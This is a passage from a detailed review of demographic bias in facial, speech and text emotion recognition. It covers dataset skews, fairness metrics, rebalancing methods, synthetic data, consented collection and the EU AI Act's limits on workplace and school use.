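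Representational bias therefore changes models in a consistent direction, but a rank correlation does not show by how much. Demographic parity hardly changed as the share of women in the training data rose from 20% to 80%. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues caution that existing measures may not capture some effects of representational bias, so its weak influence in their results does not prove that it is harmless.

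When the researchers removed all the women from either the happy or the angry faces, the networks' error rate rose by up to 5%. Removing women seemed to harm performance more than removing men. Models trained on biased data were less fair and less accurate, which the researchers argue challenges the common assumption that making models fairer makes them less accurate.

That conclusion depends partly on the test set. AffectNet's test set is much less skewed than the most extreme training sets, so a network that has learned to use gender as a clue does badly on it. The clue would help on a test set with the same skew as the training data.

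The test labels are a bigger problem. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues acknowledge that the test set is demographically unbalanced, but argue that this does no harm because their measures use rates within each group. That corrects for group sizes but not for biased labels. If AffectNet's annotators see happiness more readily in women's faces, as Chen and Joo's comparison suggests, a model that reproduces this bias will agree with the test labels and appear fair.

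The results for race are also noisier than those for gender. The test set has about 500 images per emotion, so if its racial mix resembles that of the training set, only about 35 images per emotion show Black people. Even if a model's true recall were 60% for everyone, its measured recall on 35 faces would typically be off by about 8 points. This noise helps explain why the networks had higher bias scores for race than for gender even when their training data was balanced.

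### Smiling faces predicted to be angry or sad

Concern about racial errors in commercial emotion recognition goes back at least to Lauren Rhue's *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions* (2018). Rhue ran portraits of professional basketball players through two commercial systems, Face++ and Microsoft's, and both assigned more negative emotions to Black players than to white ones. Khan and Stinson point out that the test set was small and had only two race labels.

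Khan and Stinson's own test covers seven racial groups and two research models. One model was trained on RAF-DB and is 88.98% accurate on that dataset, and the other was trained on AffectNet and is 66.29% accurate there. They ran both models on photographs from FairFace, whose annotators had labelled each person's apparent race. They then sampled up to 50 faces for each combination of race and predicted emotion, and checked by eye whether the people predicted to be angry, sad, disgusted or contemptuous were smiling or had a neutral face. The last column of the table shows what remains after subtracting the smiling and neutral faces.

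| Apparent race | Faces predicted negative | Smiling | Neutral | Any other expression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 401 | 23.4% | 32.7% | 43.9% |
| Latino | 393 | 29.8% | 42.7% | 27.5% |
| Black | 361 | 33.0% | 51.2% | 15.8% |
| Indian | 375 | 35.2% | 53.9% | 10.9% |
| East Asian | 362 | 35.6% | 47.8% | 16.6% |
| Southeast Asian | 363 | 37.7% | 41.6% | 20.7% |

The share of smiles differed from that of white faces by a statistically significant amount for every group in the table except Latino people. The difference was also not significant for Middle Eastern people, who are not in the table. The share of neutral faces differed significantly for all six groups.

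The last column is the most worrying. Among people whom the models called angry, sad, disgusted or contemptuous, 44% of white people and 16% of Black people showed an expression that might at least have been negative.

These percentages measure how reliable a negative prediction is, not how often the models mistake a smiling Black person for an angry one. The percentages could differ between groups even if a model were unbiased, although Khan and Stinson assume otherwise. In the example of the 200 men and women, "angry" predictions were less reliable for women even though the model misread happy women less often than happy men. The same could happen here if FairFace's photographs of Black people contain more smiles, or fewer frowns, than its photographs of white people. To find out, the researchers would have to count all the smiling faces in each group and how many of them the models called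 negative.

Sampling equal numbers of each predicted emotion also hides how often the models predict anger for each group. Still, someone who acts on a prediction needs to know how reliable it is. In this sample, a guard alerted to a Black visitor's negative mood would find a smiling or neutral face about five times out of six, compared with a little more than half the time for a white visitor.

Khan and Stinson also found larger discrepancies for people with darker skin. They link this to the training data, because only 4% of the images they sampled from AffectNet and RAF-DB showed people with the darkest skin tones. But they did not vary the training data, so they cannot separate the effect of having few examples from the effects of biased labels or differences in lighting. They also wanted to check the labels for racial stereotypes, but had too few images of dark-skinned people to detect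 a trend.

### More accurate models are not always fairer

To test whether better models would solve the problem, Hosseini, Pourramezan Fard and Mahoor (2025, *Faces of Fairness*) trained seven networks on 404,755 images combined from AffectNet, ExpW, FER2013 and RAF-DB. Two of these, POSTER and CEPrompt, were built for facial expressions, and the other five are general image networks.

They scored each network on equalised odds, equal opportunity, demographic parity and treatment equality. Treatment equality compares the ratio of missed cases to false alarms across groups. For each criterion, they took the emotion with the largest gap, then averaged the results over the four criteria and over age, gender and race. The bias score runs from 0 (no bias) to 100. The last column of the table gives the score without treatment equality.

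| Network | Average recall over the emotions | Bias score | Score without treatment equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| POSTER | 62.4% | 15.5 | 11.4 |
| CEPrompt | 61.7% | 15.4 | 11.5 |
| ViT | 59.2% | 19.0 | 12.0 |
| MobileNet | 57.3% | 15.6 | 11.1 |
| XceptionNet | 57.1% | 15.3 | 10.7 |
| ResNet | 54.7% | 14.6 | 10.7 |
| CLIP | 47.5% | 16.7 | 12.8 |

The two most accurate networks were not the least biased, and ResNet, which had the lowest bias score, was the second least accurate. This supports Hosseini and colleagues' main conclusion that high accuracy does not guarantee fairness. The support for their ranking of the networks is much weaker, because five of the seven scores lie within one point of each other and ViT is clearly the most biased only because of treatment equality. That criterion compares ratios of errors, which can swing widely when a group has few examples, and picking the worst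 emotion each time makes such swings more likely to affect the score. Without treatment equality, CLIP has the highest score and the differences are small.

Race had the highest bias score in every network, and age had the lowest. In recall alone, the largest gap between racial groups was about 19 to 27 points, depending on the network, and it usually occurred for surprise, sadness or fear.

The parity part of the score has the weakness described earlier. In the four datasets combined, 53% of the women and 35% of the men are labeled "happy". If the test images have a similar mix, a network that matched every label would predict happiness about 18 percentage points more often for women. The seven networks had gaps of 14 to 16 points, so on this criterion they mostly reproduced the labels, which may themselves be biased.

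The demographic labels also come from a program, DeepFace, and its results differ from those of FairFace's model, which Dominguez-Catena and colleagues used. DeepFace classified as women only 38% of the people in the four datasets, whereas FairFace's model classified as women half of those in AffectNet, by far the largest of the four. At least one program must be making many errors. Hosseini and colleagues accept that such errors may be systematic, particularly for race, and warn against reading too much into the absolute size of the scores.

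### Errors in speech and text

In speech, the most studied difference is between men and women. Lin, Wu and colleagues (*Emo-bias*, 2024) trained 96 models, one for each combination of 16 ways of representing sound and six datasets. Overall, the models recognised emotion slightly better in women's voices, but the differences for individual emotions were much larger. On the Mandarin BIIC-Podcast dataset, the F1 score for happiness was about 29 points higher for women, and the score for neutral speech was about 25 points higher for men.

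Changing the sound representation made little difference, so Lin and colleagues examined the training data. For each dataset, they measured how much more often each emotion occurred among women than among men, and correlated this with the gap in F1 scores. The table gives the average correlation over the 16 representations.

| Dataset | Material | Emotions | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
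| MSP-Improv | Acted, English | 4 | 0.82 |
| CREMA-D | Acted, English | 6 | 0.77 |
| IEMOCAP | Acted, English | 9 | 0.68 |
| BIIC-NNIME | Acted, Mandarin | 11 | 0.58 |
| BIIC-Podcast | Podcasts, Mandarin | 8 | 0.44 |
| MSP-Podcast | Podcasts, English | 8 | 0.40 |

The researchers conclude that differences in the training data strongly influence gender bias, especially in acted datasets. But F1 depends on how common an emotion is in the test data, even when a model's error rates are the same for men and women. Suppose a model recognises 60% of happy clips and mistakes 10% of other clips for happy ones, for both men and women. If half of the women's clips are happy but only a fifth of the men's are, its F1 is 0.71 for women and 0.60 for men. The training and test clips come from the same dataset and probably share the same skew, so some of the correlation would appear even if the error rates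 were equal. Each correlation is also based on only four to eleven emotions.

Researchers can avoid this problem by changing the training data and leaving the test data alone, as Dominguez-Catena and colleagues did for faces. Lin, Chou and colleagues (2025) use this design for speech in *EMO-Debias* to compare 13 correction methods, with imbalances between men and women of up to 40 to 1 within each emotion. They report that earlier studies often found models favouring female speakers.

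But *Modeling speech emotion with label variance and analyzing performance across speakers* (2025) describes a model that did worse for women on both of its test sets. Its scores, based on average recall, were 45.8 for women and 50.4 for men on one test set, and 28.6 for women and 44.8 for men on the other. Most of the training speech came from men, which the researchers think probably contributed to the gap. Together, the studies suggest that the direction of the gap depends on the data, and that neither gender's voice is inherently harder to read.

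Much less is known about how errors vary with age. According to *How to Explore Biases in Speech Emotion AI with Users?* (2025), only five of 92 speech datasets include people aged 65 or over. With so few recordings, developers can hardly measure how often a system misreads older voices, let alone correct those errors.

Speech systems can also fail for people who are not actors, and almost all users of real systems are in this group. *MAJIC* (2026) tested existing methods on new recordings of people without professional training. One method was about 85% accurate on professional actors and 65% on non-actors. A second, which also analysed the words, fell from 88% to 44%. The paper attributes the drop to the formants, the resonances of the vocal tract, which differed clearly between emotions in the actors' speech but overlapped in the non-actors'. New recordings also bring different rooms and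 microphones, so acting skill may not explain the whole drop.

Language is another source of unequal errors. Elobaid (2026), in *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models*, tested four general models that accept text, images, sound and video. Accuracy on the audio tasks differed widely by age, gender and language, while the gaps for images and video were smaller. The tasks included transcribing speech and identifying languages, but not recognising emotion. Similar gaps might still appear when developers use such models to recognise emotion in voices.

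The clearest evidence of unequal errors on a dialect comes from text. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) examines how emotion models handle African American Vernacular English, a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary. On texts with many features of the dialect, the models falsely predicted anger and disgust disproportionately often and recognised joy poorly. On Twitter posts from Los Angeles, they predicted more anger and less joy in neighbourhoods with a larger share of Black residents.

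The errors on dialect texts are stronger evidence that the models were wrong than the neighbourhood pattern is, because the researchers could compare the predictions with human labels. The neighbourhood pattern may only reflect people in different places writing about different things. The researchers also found that African American annotators saw more emotion in the texts than other annotators did, perhaps because outsiders miss emotion in ambiguous passages, so how accurate the models appear depends on who labels the texts.

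### Separating the causes

Unequal errors can come from too few examples of a group, a link between group and emotion in the data, biased labels, or lower-quality images or recordings of some groups. Each cause needs a different remedy.

Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2022), in *Assessing Demographic Bias Transfer from Dataset to Model*, separate the first two. They trained the same type of network on random portions of AffectNet, which kept its demographic mix, and on versions balanced by race or gender. The table gives accuracy and overall disparity, which is 0 when recall is the same for every group and 1 when the model recognises only one group.

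| Training data | Images | Accuracy | Disparity by race | Disparity by gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 1% | 2,839 | 33.5% | 0.422 | 0.264 |
| Random 13% | 36,907 | 48.4% | 0.284 | 0.144 |
| Balanced by race | 32,452 | 45.7% | 0.297 | 0.177 |
| Random 36% | 102,204 | 51.1% | 0.289 | 0.157 |
| Balanced by gender | 117,790 | 51.8% | 0.273 | 0.091 |
| Men only | 117,790 | 50.7% | 0.277 | 0.185 |
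| Women only | 117,790 | 50.2% | 0.315 | 0.242 |
| Everything | 283,901 | 55.8% | 0.268 | 0.133 |

More data reduced both disparities even though the mix of people stayed the same, so a shortage of examples is itself a cause of disparity. But part of the drop comes from measuring disparity relative to the best group's recall, which makes a 5-point gap count for more when that recall is 35% than when it is 55%.

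The link between gender and emotion in the training data was clearly a cause of unequal errors. AffectNet has equal numbers of men and women overall, so balancing them within each emotion removed only the stereotypical bias. This reduced the gender disparity to 0.091, compared with 0.157 for a random sample of similar size, without reducing accuracy. Networks trained only on men or only on women had disparities of 0.185 and 0.242, so leaving out one gender also increases the disparity. The pattern was the same in FER+, a relabelled version of FER2013.

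Balancing the data by race did not reduce the racial disparity, and accuracy was nearly three points lower than with the random 13% sample. The researchers suggest that image quality may differ between racial groups, or that the groups may express emotions differently, but they tested neither explanation.

The measured racial disparities may be mostly due to chance. The test set has 4,000 images in eight categories, or about 500 each. If its racial mix matches that of the training set, only about seven images per emotion show Southeast Asian people and nine show Indian people. By a rough calculation, a model with a true recall of 50% for every group would still have a racial disparity of about 0.25, because it would usually happen to score well on one of the small groups. The measured values, 0.27 to 0.30, are barely higher. With about 250 images of each gender per emotion, the same calculation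 gives a gender disparity of about 0.07. The experiment could therefore detect the effect of balancing by gender, but probably not a moderate effect of balancing by race.

In *Addressing Racial Bias in Facial Emotion Recognition* (2023), models trained on CAFE, a set of posed faces, came closer to demographic parity as the training data became more racially balanced, then levelled off. Equalised odds followed no clear trend. With AffectNet, neither measure showed a clear trend. The researchers mention errors in the estimated race labels as one possible reason, and annotation bias as another problem that changing the mix of people in the data cannot fix.

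Chen and Joo's relabelling experiment comes closest to isolating the effect of biased labels, but it also balanced the numbers of men and women, so its results can't be attributed to the labels alone.

None of these studies isolates the effect of image quality, but Hosseini and colleagues show that networks can detect it or something similar. They trained a network to identify which dataset a face came from, and it usually succeeded for FER2013, ExpW and AffectNet, which differ in resolution, cropping and lighting. If photographs of one group come more often from blurry or badly lit sources, a network could learn that difference along with the emotion. A developer could test this by blurring or darkening the training images of one group at a time and measuring the change in recall for that group.

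### Documented use and documented harm

Organisations have used this kind of software on job applicants, pupils and employees. The American company HireVue analysed applicants' faces in recorded interviews. In 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate the company, and by January 2021 HireVue had stopped using facial analysis. In 2018 Chinese media reported that a school in Hangzhou had installed classroom cameras that sorted pupils' expressions into categories such as happy and angry. In 2019 *The New York Times* described software at a call centre of the insurer MetLife that analysed employees' conversations and prompted them to sound more energetic or empathetic.

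These cases show that people have been subject to such systems, often with little power to refuse, but not that anyone lost a job, a grade or a bonus because a system misread their face or voice, or that such losses fell more heavily on one group.

The research mostly describes potential harms. Khan and Stinson worry about automated interviews and about security systems that would treat dark-skinned people as prone to anger. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* says that speakers of African American Vernacular English risk reduced opportunities at work and poor communication with healthcare providers. Lin, Chou and colleagues warn that a mental health system that misreads men could delay their treatment. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues give the example of a pain recognition system that leaves infants from minority groups in untreated pain.

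Research on people supports some of these fears. Khan and Stinson cite work that found Black children were more likely than white children to seem angry to others at school, and work that linked harsher criminal sentences to the appearance of defendants' faces. These studies show that people's misjudgements of faces can have serious consequences. Software could repeat such a misjudgement for thousands of people, but it could have little effect if the people in charge ignore its output.

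To prove that a particular system caused harm, an investigator would need records that companies and schools seldom publish: the system's output for each person, independent evidence of whether that output was right, and the decision that followed. The investigator could then check whether one group received more wrong outputs and whether those errors changed the decisions.

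## Better collection, rebalancing and legal limits

### Discarding examples or weighting them

The simplest correction for a skewed dataset is to discard examples until the groups match. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues did this to AffectNet before they deliberately added bias. For each emotion, they cut every racial group to the size of the smallest. FairFace had classified only 680 of the angry faces as East Asian, so they kept 680 angry faces from each group and discarded 96% of the angry white faces.

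This left 74,550 of the 282,853 images, none of which show Indian or Southeast Asian faces. The table compares this version and the gender-balanced one with two stricter versions, calculated from the same counts.

| What is equal within each emotion | Images left | Share of AffectNet |
|---|---|---|
| Men and women | 234,750 | 83% |
| Five racial groups | 74,550 | 26% |
| All seven racial groups | 28,028 | 10% |
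| Five racial groups, with every emotion also the same size | 6,055 | 2% |

Balancing AffectNet by gender removes little data, because the dataset has plenty of men and women for most emotions. In the 2022 experiment, it reduced the gender disparity without lowering accuracy. Balancing by race removes most of the data. The error rate in the race experiments was 8% higher than in the gender experiments, and Dominguez-Catena and colleagues attribute this to the smaller training sets. The race-balanced version is still 43% happy faces and 1% disgusted ones, because balancing by race does not balance the emotions.

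A developer can instead keep every image and change how much each one counts. A network learns by reducing its total penalty for wrong answers, known as the loss, and the developer can multiply each image's penalty by a weight:

weight = expected count / observed count

Reweighting can correct a gender imbalance within an emotion without discarding images. If women made up the same share of every emotion in AffectNet, it would have 12,514 images of angry women. It has 6,962, so each gets a weight of 1.80, while each image of an angry man gets 0.69. Images of women then make up 50.5% of the total weight among angry faces, the same as their share of the whole dataset.

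Weighting becomes riskier when a group is very small. To give all seven racial groups the same total weight among angry faces, a developer would have to count each of the 267 Southeast Asian faces 64 times as much as a white one. One mislabelled photograph would then do as much damage as 64 mislabelled photographs of white people. Statisticians estimate how much information survives such weighting with the effective sample size:

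effective size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

For the 24,765 angry faces, this comes to about 5,700, compared with 1,869 if the developer discarded images until all seven groups had 267. These numbers are only a guide, because the formula applies to averages and a neural network is more complicated. They suggest that weighting wastes less data than discarding images but cannot make up for faces that nobody collected.

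Changing the loss function does not always overcome class imbalance. Busso and colleagues trained their baseline models for MSP-Podcast with focal loss, which reduces the penalty for clips that the model already classifies confidently. On the main test set, their best model had an F1 of 0.297 when every emotion counted equally (macro-F1) and 0.394 when every clip counted equally. They attribute the gap to the dominance of common emotions. They did not report results for the same model with an ordinary loss, so focal loss may have helped somewhat.

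Discarding and weighting also leave the labels unchanged. If annotators see happiness too readily in women's faces, balancing the dataset won't remove those mistakes, so Chen and Joo changed the training objective instead. Hosseini and colleagues cite further studies in which errors remained unequal after corrections to the data. One traced bias to the design of the network itself, and another found that networks gave less attention to darker-skinned faces. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that developers have to address the data and the model together.

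### How the MSP-Podcast team collected natural speech

Rebalancing works on whatever a team has already gathered. The MSP-Podcast project, which began in 2015, shows what it takes to gather something better.

The team first looked for podcasts with clean sound, English speech, emotional subjects, varied speakers and a suitable licence. They found 79% of the 6,007 podcasts by hand and the rest with a script. About 91% carry a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone share and adapt the recording if they credit its source. The team saved screenshots of the licences because publishers sometimes take podcasts down.

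A licence can settle copyright without addressing the speakers' privacy. A podcast's publisher can license an episode without asking the guests whether strangers may rate their voices for emotion. Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025), in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, warn that many dataset developers wrongly assume Creative Commons licences resolve privacy concerns.

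Next, software split the podcasts into turns by a single speaker. The team wanted clips of 2.75 to 11 seconds, long enough for a listener to judge the emotion and short enough for it to stay the same. They cut longer turns at pauses of at least 0.3 seconds and dropped clips with background music, noise, several voices or fewer than five words. This left millions of clips, most of them probably neutral.

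To find the emotional clips, the team ran many emotion models over the collection, ranked the clips by more than 48 criteria, with separate lists for men and women, and selected from the top of the lists. A trained evaluator then listened to each selected clip and rejected those with remaining problems, including profanity. Rejecting clips with swearing may have removed some of the most natural expressions of anger.

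The last step was labelling. Around September 2021, the team noticed that workers on the crowdsourcing platform were taking new tasks the moment they appeared, and that some had labelled every clip in a batch "happy". The team suspected bots and eventually removed 430 workers and their 44,968 annotations. It also hired students at the University of Texas at Dallas, who had to pass a screening test. The final dataset has 66% of its annotations from 75 students and the rest from 13,205 crowd workers.

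Each student received a weekly report comparing their level of agreement with the other students'. Students whose agreement fell too low had to re-rate clips they had rated differently from the others, and then saw the others' answers. This catches carelessness, but it also trains people to hear emotion as the other raters do. A student who heard less anger in some accents than the majority did would look like a poor rater, even if the majority was biased. The release includes each rater's age and gender, so researchers can at least check whether ratings differ by age or gender.

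### Does selecting clips with a model bring acted emotion back?

The team trained its selection models partly on CREMA-D, IEMOCAP and MSP-Improv, all of which are acted. A model trained on actors' anger may rank similar-sounding clips highly and miss quiet irritation, so raters never hear it. The final dataset would contain only natural speech, but it would be the natural speech that most resembles acting.

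Other researchers raised this worry early on. In response, Busso and colleagues used many different models, including some trained on text or on earlier podcast clips. They also built a test set, Test 2, without the selection step, labelling every usable clip from 117 podcasts. The table compares Test 2 with the rest of the dataset.

| Label | Rest of the dataset | Test 2, no model selection |
|---|---|---|
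| Neutral | 28.6% | 45.8% |
| Happy | 22.1% | 18.9% |
| Angry | 14.1% | 3.6% |
| Sad | 9.5% | 3.9% |
| Surprised | 2.3% | 2.7% |
| Contemptuous | 2.2% | 2.1% |
| Disgusted | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| Fearful | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Other, or no agreement | 19.3% | 21.3% |

Selection made anger almost four times as common and sadness more than twice as common. It did not make fear more common, and it barely increased disgust, contempt or surprise. Podcasts may contain too little fear for any model to find, or real fear may sound so unlike acted fear that the models missed it. The 117 podcasts have their own mix of subjects, so small differences in the table mean little.

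Models trained on the selected clips did worse on Test 2. The best baseline's macro-F1 was 0.206, compared with 0.297 on the main test set, and its concordance with the raters on arousal fell from 0.724 to 0.547. This is consistent with selection bias, but does not establish that the selected clips differ from ordinary talk. Raters also agreed with each other much less on Test 2, which Busso and colleagues attribute to its large share of neutral speech, and concordance tends to be lower when ratings vary little.

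The team recorded why it chose each clip, which would allow a more direct test. Researchers could check whether angry clips found by models trained on actors are louder, more varied in pitch or easier to recognise than angry clips found by other models.

### Mixing acted and natural speech

Fear is rare even in 409 hours of podcasts, so a developer might use acted recordings for fear and natural recordings for the other emotions. Dusha, a Russian dataset of about 347 hours, already combines speech acted by non-professionals with podcast clips.

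The evidence that mixing helps is thin. According to Wongpithayadisai and colleagues, Neumann and Vu found in 2017 that a model trained only on IEMOCAP's improvised dialogues did better than one trained on both the improvised and scripted dialogues. Wongpithayadisai and colleagues ran the same comparison on their Thai recordings and got a different result, which they attribute to language and collection method. They suggest that fixed sentences may have made the Thai labels more consistent. Both experiments mixed two kinds of acting, as did Ismail's, in which adding CREMA-D clips to IEMOCAP barely changed the average accuracy.

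Mixing sources can also let a model learn a new shortcut. If all the fearful clips come from a quiet studio and all the neutral ones from podcasts, the model can detect fear by the lack of background noise. This is stereotypical bias with the recording source in place of the demographic group, and a developer can also measure it with Cramér's V. Avoiding it requires each source to supply every emotion, so the actors must also record neutral speech and the team must find at least some natural recordings of fear.

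It may be safer to train in stages, first on acted speech and then on a smaller amount of natural speech from the intended setting. In a similar approach, Halmai and Gosztolya needed only 10 to 20 hours of Mandarin to adapt a model trained on English podcasts. Testing two models on the same natural recordings, one trained on natural speech alone and the other on natural and acted speech, would show whether the acted speech helps.

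### Photographs from people who agreed to take part

Scraped datasets have no reliable record of who is in them. Xiang and colleagues, at Sony AI, tried to show that a team can collect varied photographs with consent. Their Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), published in November 2025, has 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. Participants reported their own pronouns, ancestry and age, and can withdraw their pictures without losing their payment. Of the images, 44.7% come from Africa and about 10% from Europe and North America combined.

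Developers can use these records to look for the cause of an error. Face-parsing models, which divide a picture of a face into parts such as nose and hair, did worse on older people, and much of the gap came from poor results on grey or white facial hair. A developer who knows this can collect pictures of grey beards, which is cheaper and more precise than collecting more pictures of older people.

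However, FHIBE cannot show whether an emotion recognition system is accurate. Xiang and colleagues describe annotations for such things as pose, hair, skin tone, lighting and activity, but not emotion, and none of the eight specialised tasks they tested is emotion recognition. A developer could run a system on the images and see whether it predicts anger more often for one group, but without emotion labels the developer could not tell whether the model was biased or the groups' expressions really differed. Khan and Stinson had the same difficulty with FairFace's photographs.

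FHIBE's participants described each photograph themselves, and a similar project on emotion could ask its participants what they were feeling when each photograph was taken. Those labels would be closer to felt emotion than the ones annotators give to strangers' faces. But people would still choose which photographs to keep and submit, so smiles for the camera would probably be as common as on Flickr.

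A consented emotion dataset would be expensive to build. The FHIBE team bought 28,703 images for nearly $308,500 and kept 36% of them. Checking, legal services and the data platform cost about another $450,000. At the same price and rejection rate, it would cost about $8.5 million to buy as many usable images as AffectNet has in its emotion-labelled training set, before any emotion labelling. Consented collections are therefore more realistic as test sets than as training sets, and FHIBE was made for evaluation.

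Self-reported labels also depend on honest participants. The data vendors paid more for people who were hard to recruit, which gave people an incentive to submit somebody else's picture. Xiang and colleagues removed 3,848 suspicious images, which were more likely to show older people and people with lighter skin. They estimate that about 3.5% of the remaining participants were suspicious. FHIBE also excludes children and requires participants to pass a short English test, so it leaves out some of the people who are already missing from emotion datasets.

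### Synthetic faces and voices

Developers can generate as many faces as they need without consent from anyone pictured. But a generator learns from photographs, so it may reproduce their skew.

*Bias and Diversity in Synthetic-based Face Recognition* (Huber, Luu and colleagues, 2023) compared three synthetic datasets with the real ones used to train their generators. The datasets were for identifying people, not recognising emotions. The mix of gender, ethnicity, age and head position was similar in the synthetic and the real data.

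Some generators make the skew worse. In *Analyzing Bias in Diffusion-based Face Generation Models*, Perera and Patel (2023) trained a diffusion model, which produces a picture by gradually removing noise, on 28,760 faces. White faces made up 57.5% of the training data and 66% of the output. Diffusion models trained on balanced data still drifted towards one group or another, depending on the dataset and its size. Generative adversarial networks, an older type of generator, kept the balance better when they had enough data. Huber and colleagues' datasets came from this older type, which may explain why they found that generators copied the skew but did not amplify it.

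Developers today are more likely to type a description into a ready-made image generator, and the emotion word in that description changes who appears. In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026) asked eight such models for portraits of a happy, sad, angry, surprised, disgusted or fearful person, and for portraits with no emotion named. They used FairFace to estimate the demographics of the 56,000 faces produced.

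When the prompt had no emotion word, 49.0% of the generated faces were white and 26.3% were Asian. With "disgusted" in the prompt, 81.4% were white and 2.1% were Asian. With "angry", the share of people aged 40 to 59 rose from 7.5% to 53.8%. All four negative emotions produced more men. In AffectNet, white people make up 68% of the disgusted faces and 68% of all faces. A developer who added generated faces to make up for AffectNet's shortage of disgusted ones would therefore introduce a racial stereotype that the dataset lacks.

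Naming the group in the prompt avoids much of this problem. To check FairFace, Wei and colleagues requested 100 faces for every combination of gender, race and age, and FairFace recovered the requested gender almost every time. A developer could fill quotas the same way, but quotas don't control how naturally the faces express an emotion. Several models often drew fearful people covering their faces with both hands, which looks more like a stage gesture than something a camera would often catch. The label on a generated face is also only the word in the prompt, so it has the same weakness as an actor's intended label, and no actor even tried to convey the emotion.

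These studies cover only faces. Speech generators could have similar problems, particularly if trained on acted recordings. Busso and colleagues helped turn the roughly 5,000 hours of original MSP-Podcast recordings into NaturalVoices, a dataset for voice conversion and other speech generation. Generators trained on it would learn from unscripted voices, though only from the kind of people who appear in podcasts.

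### What the EU AI Act bans and what it allows

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, restricts how organisations may use emotion recognition, regardless of how good the data is. Article 5 bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and companies that break it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's guidelines treat recruitment as part of the workplace, so the ban would cover software that infers applicants' emotions from their faces in recorded interviews.

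Recital 44, which gives the reasons for the ban, lists "the limited reliability, the lack of specificity and the limited generalisability" of these systems as shortcomings. Barrett and colleagues used the same three criteria in their review, asking whether people usually show the expected facial expression when they feel an emotion, whether they show it only then, and whether the pattern holds across cultures and situations. The recital adds that employees and pupils have less power than the institutions watching them.

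The scientific objections would apply equally in a shop or at a border, so the imbalance of power must be why the ban covers only work and education. The Act's definition of emotion recognition includes only systems that use biometric data, such as a face or a voice. Software that infers an employee's emotions from the wording of emails therefore falls outside the ban, although some of the clearest evidence of unequal errors concerns text in African American Vernacular English. The definition also excludes detecting pain or tiredness, so the ban does not cover systems that warn sleepy drivers.

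Most other emotion recognition systems, such as one that detects anger in a customer's voice, are legal but "high-risk". Their providers will have to manage risks, document the system and allow for human oversight. Article 10 also requires providers to look for biases and to use training and test data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible for the intended purpose. A provider who trained a customer hotline system only on CREMA-D would find it hard to argue that 91 actors speaking 12 sentences represent the callers.

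These duties do not apply yet. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026), an amendment postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, including emotion recognition, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A separate duty to tell people when an emotion recognition system is being used on them took effect on 2 August 2026, with an exception for lawful crime detection.

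### Repairing the data or not using the system

Companies are still interested in the banned uses. The Irish Times' *Workplace mood-monitoring tech may not be something to smile about* (2026) lists Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Meta among the companies interested in data on how people feel at work, and patent records show the same interest across many technology firms. A patent does not mean that a product exists, but it makes whether to build one a practical question.

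Most researchers who build or audit datasets favour repair. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues argue that reducing dataset bias could make systems fairer and more accurate. Busso and colleagues present their corpus as a basis for systems that work outside the laboratory. The best argument for repair is that developers can measure many of these errors, some errors shrink when the data improves, and people will use the systems whether or not anyone repairs them.

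Others want to keep the systems out of important decisions. The AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, urged regulators in its *2019 Report* to ban emotion recognition in decisions that affect people's lives and opportunities. The EU's data protection authorities went further in 2021, asking lawmakers to prohibit AI that infers emotions, with narrow exceptions such as health. Microsoft said in 2022 that it would remove the emotion feature from its public face analysis service, citing the lack of scientific agreement on what emotions are and the difficulty of generalising across uses and groups.

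Better data addresses only part of their case. It can reduce failures on unfamiliar people and recordings, but it can't make a scowl specific to anger. In the earlier example, 70% of scowls came from people who were not angry, and a perfectly balanced dataset of scowls would not change that figure. Greater accuracy also doesn't help an employee who does not want her employer to know her mood. A more accurate system intrudes on her more, and it may make her manager more likely to trust the output when it is wrong.

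The two sides disagree less when the system's purpose is clear. Animators who want a character to look sad need only good labels of perceived emotion, which representative raters can supply. A patient who agrees to mood tracking can correct the system's mistakes, and the developer can test the system against his reports. An employer or a school usually has neither a reliable record of what people felt nor their free consent, and rebalancing AffectNet cannot supply either.
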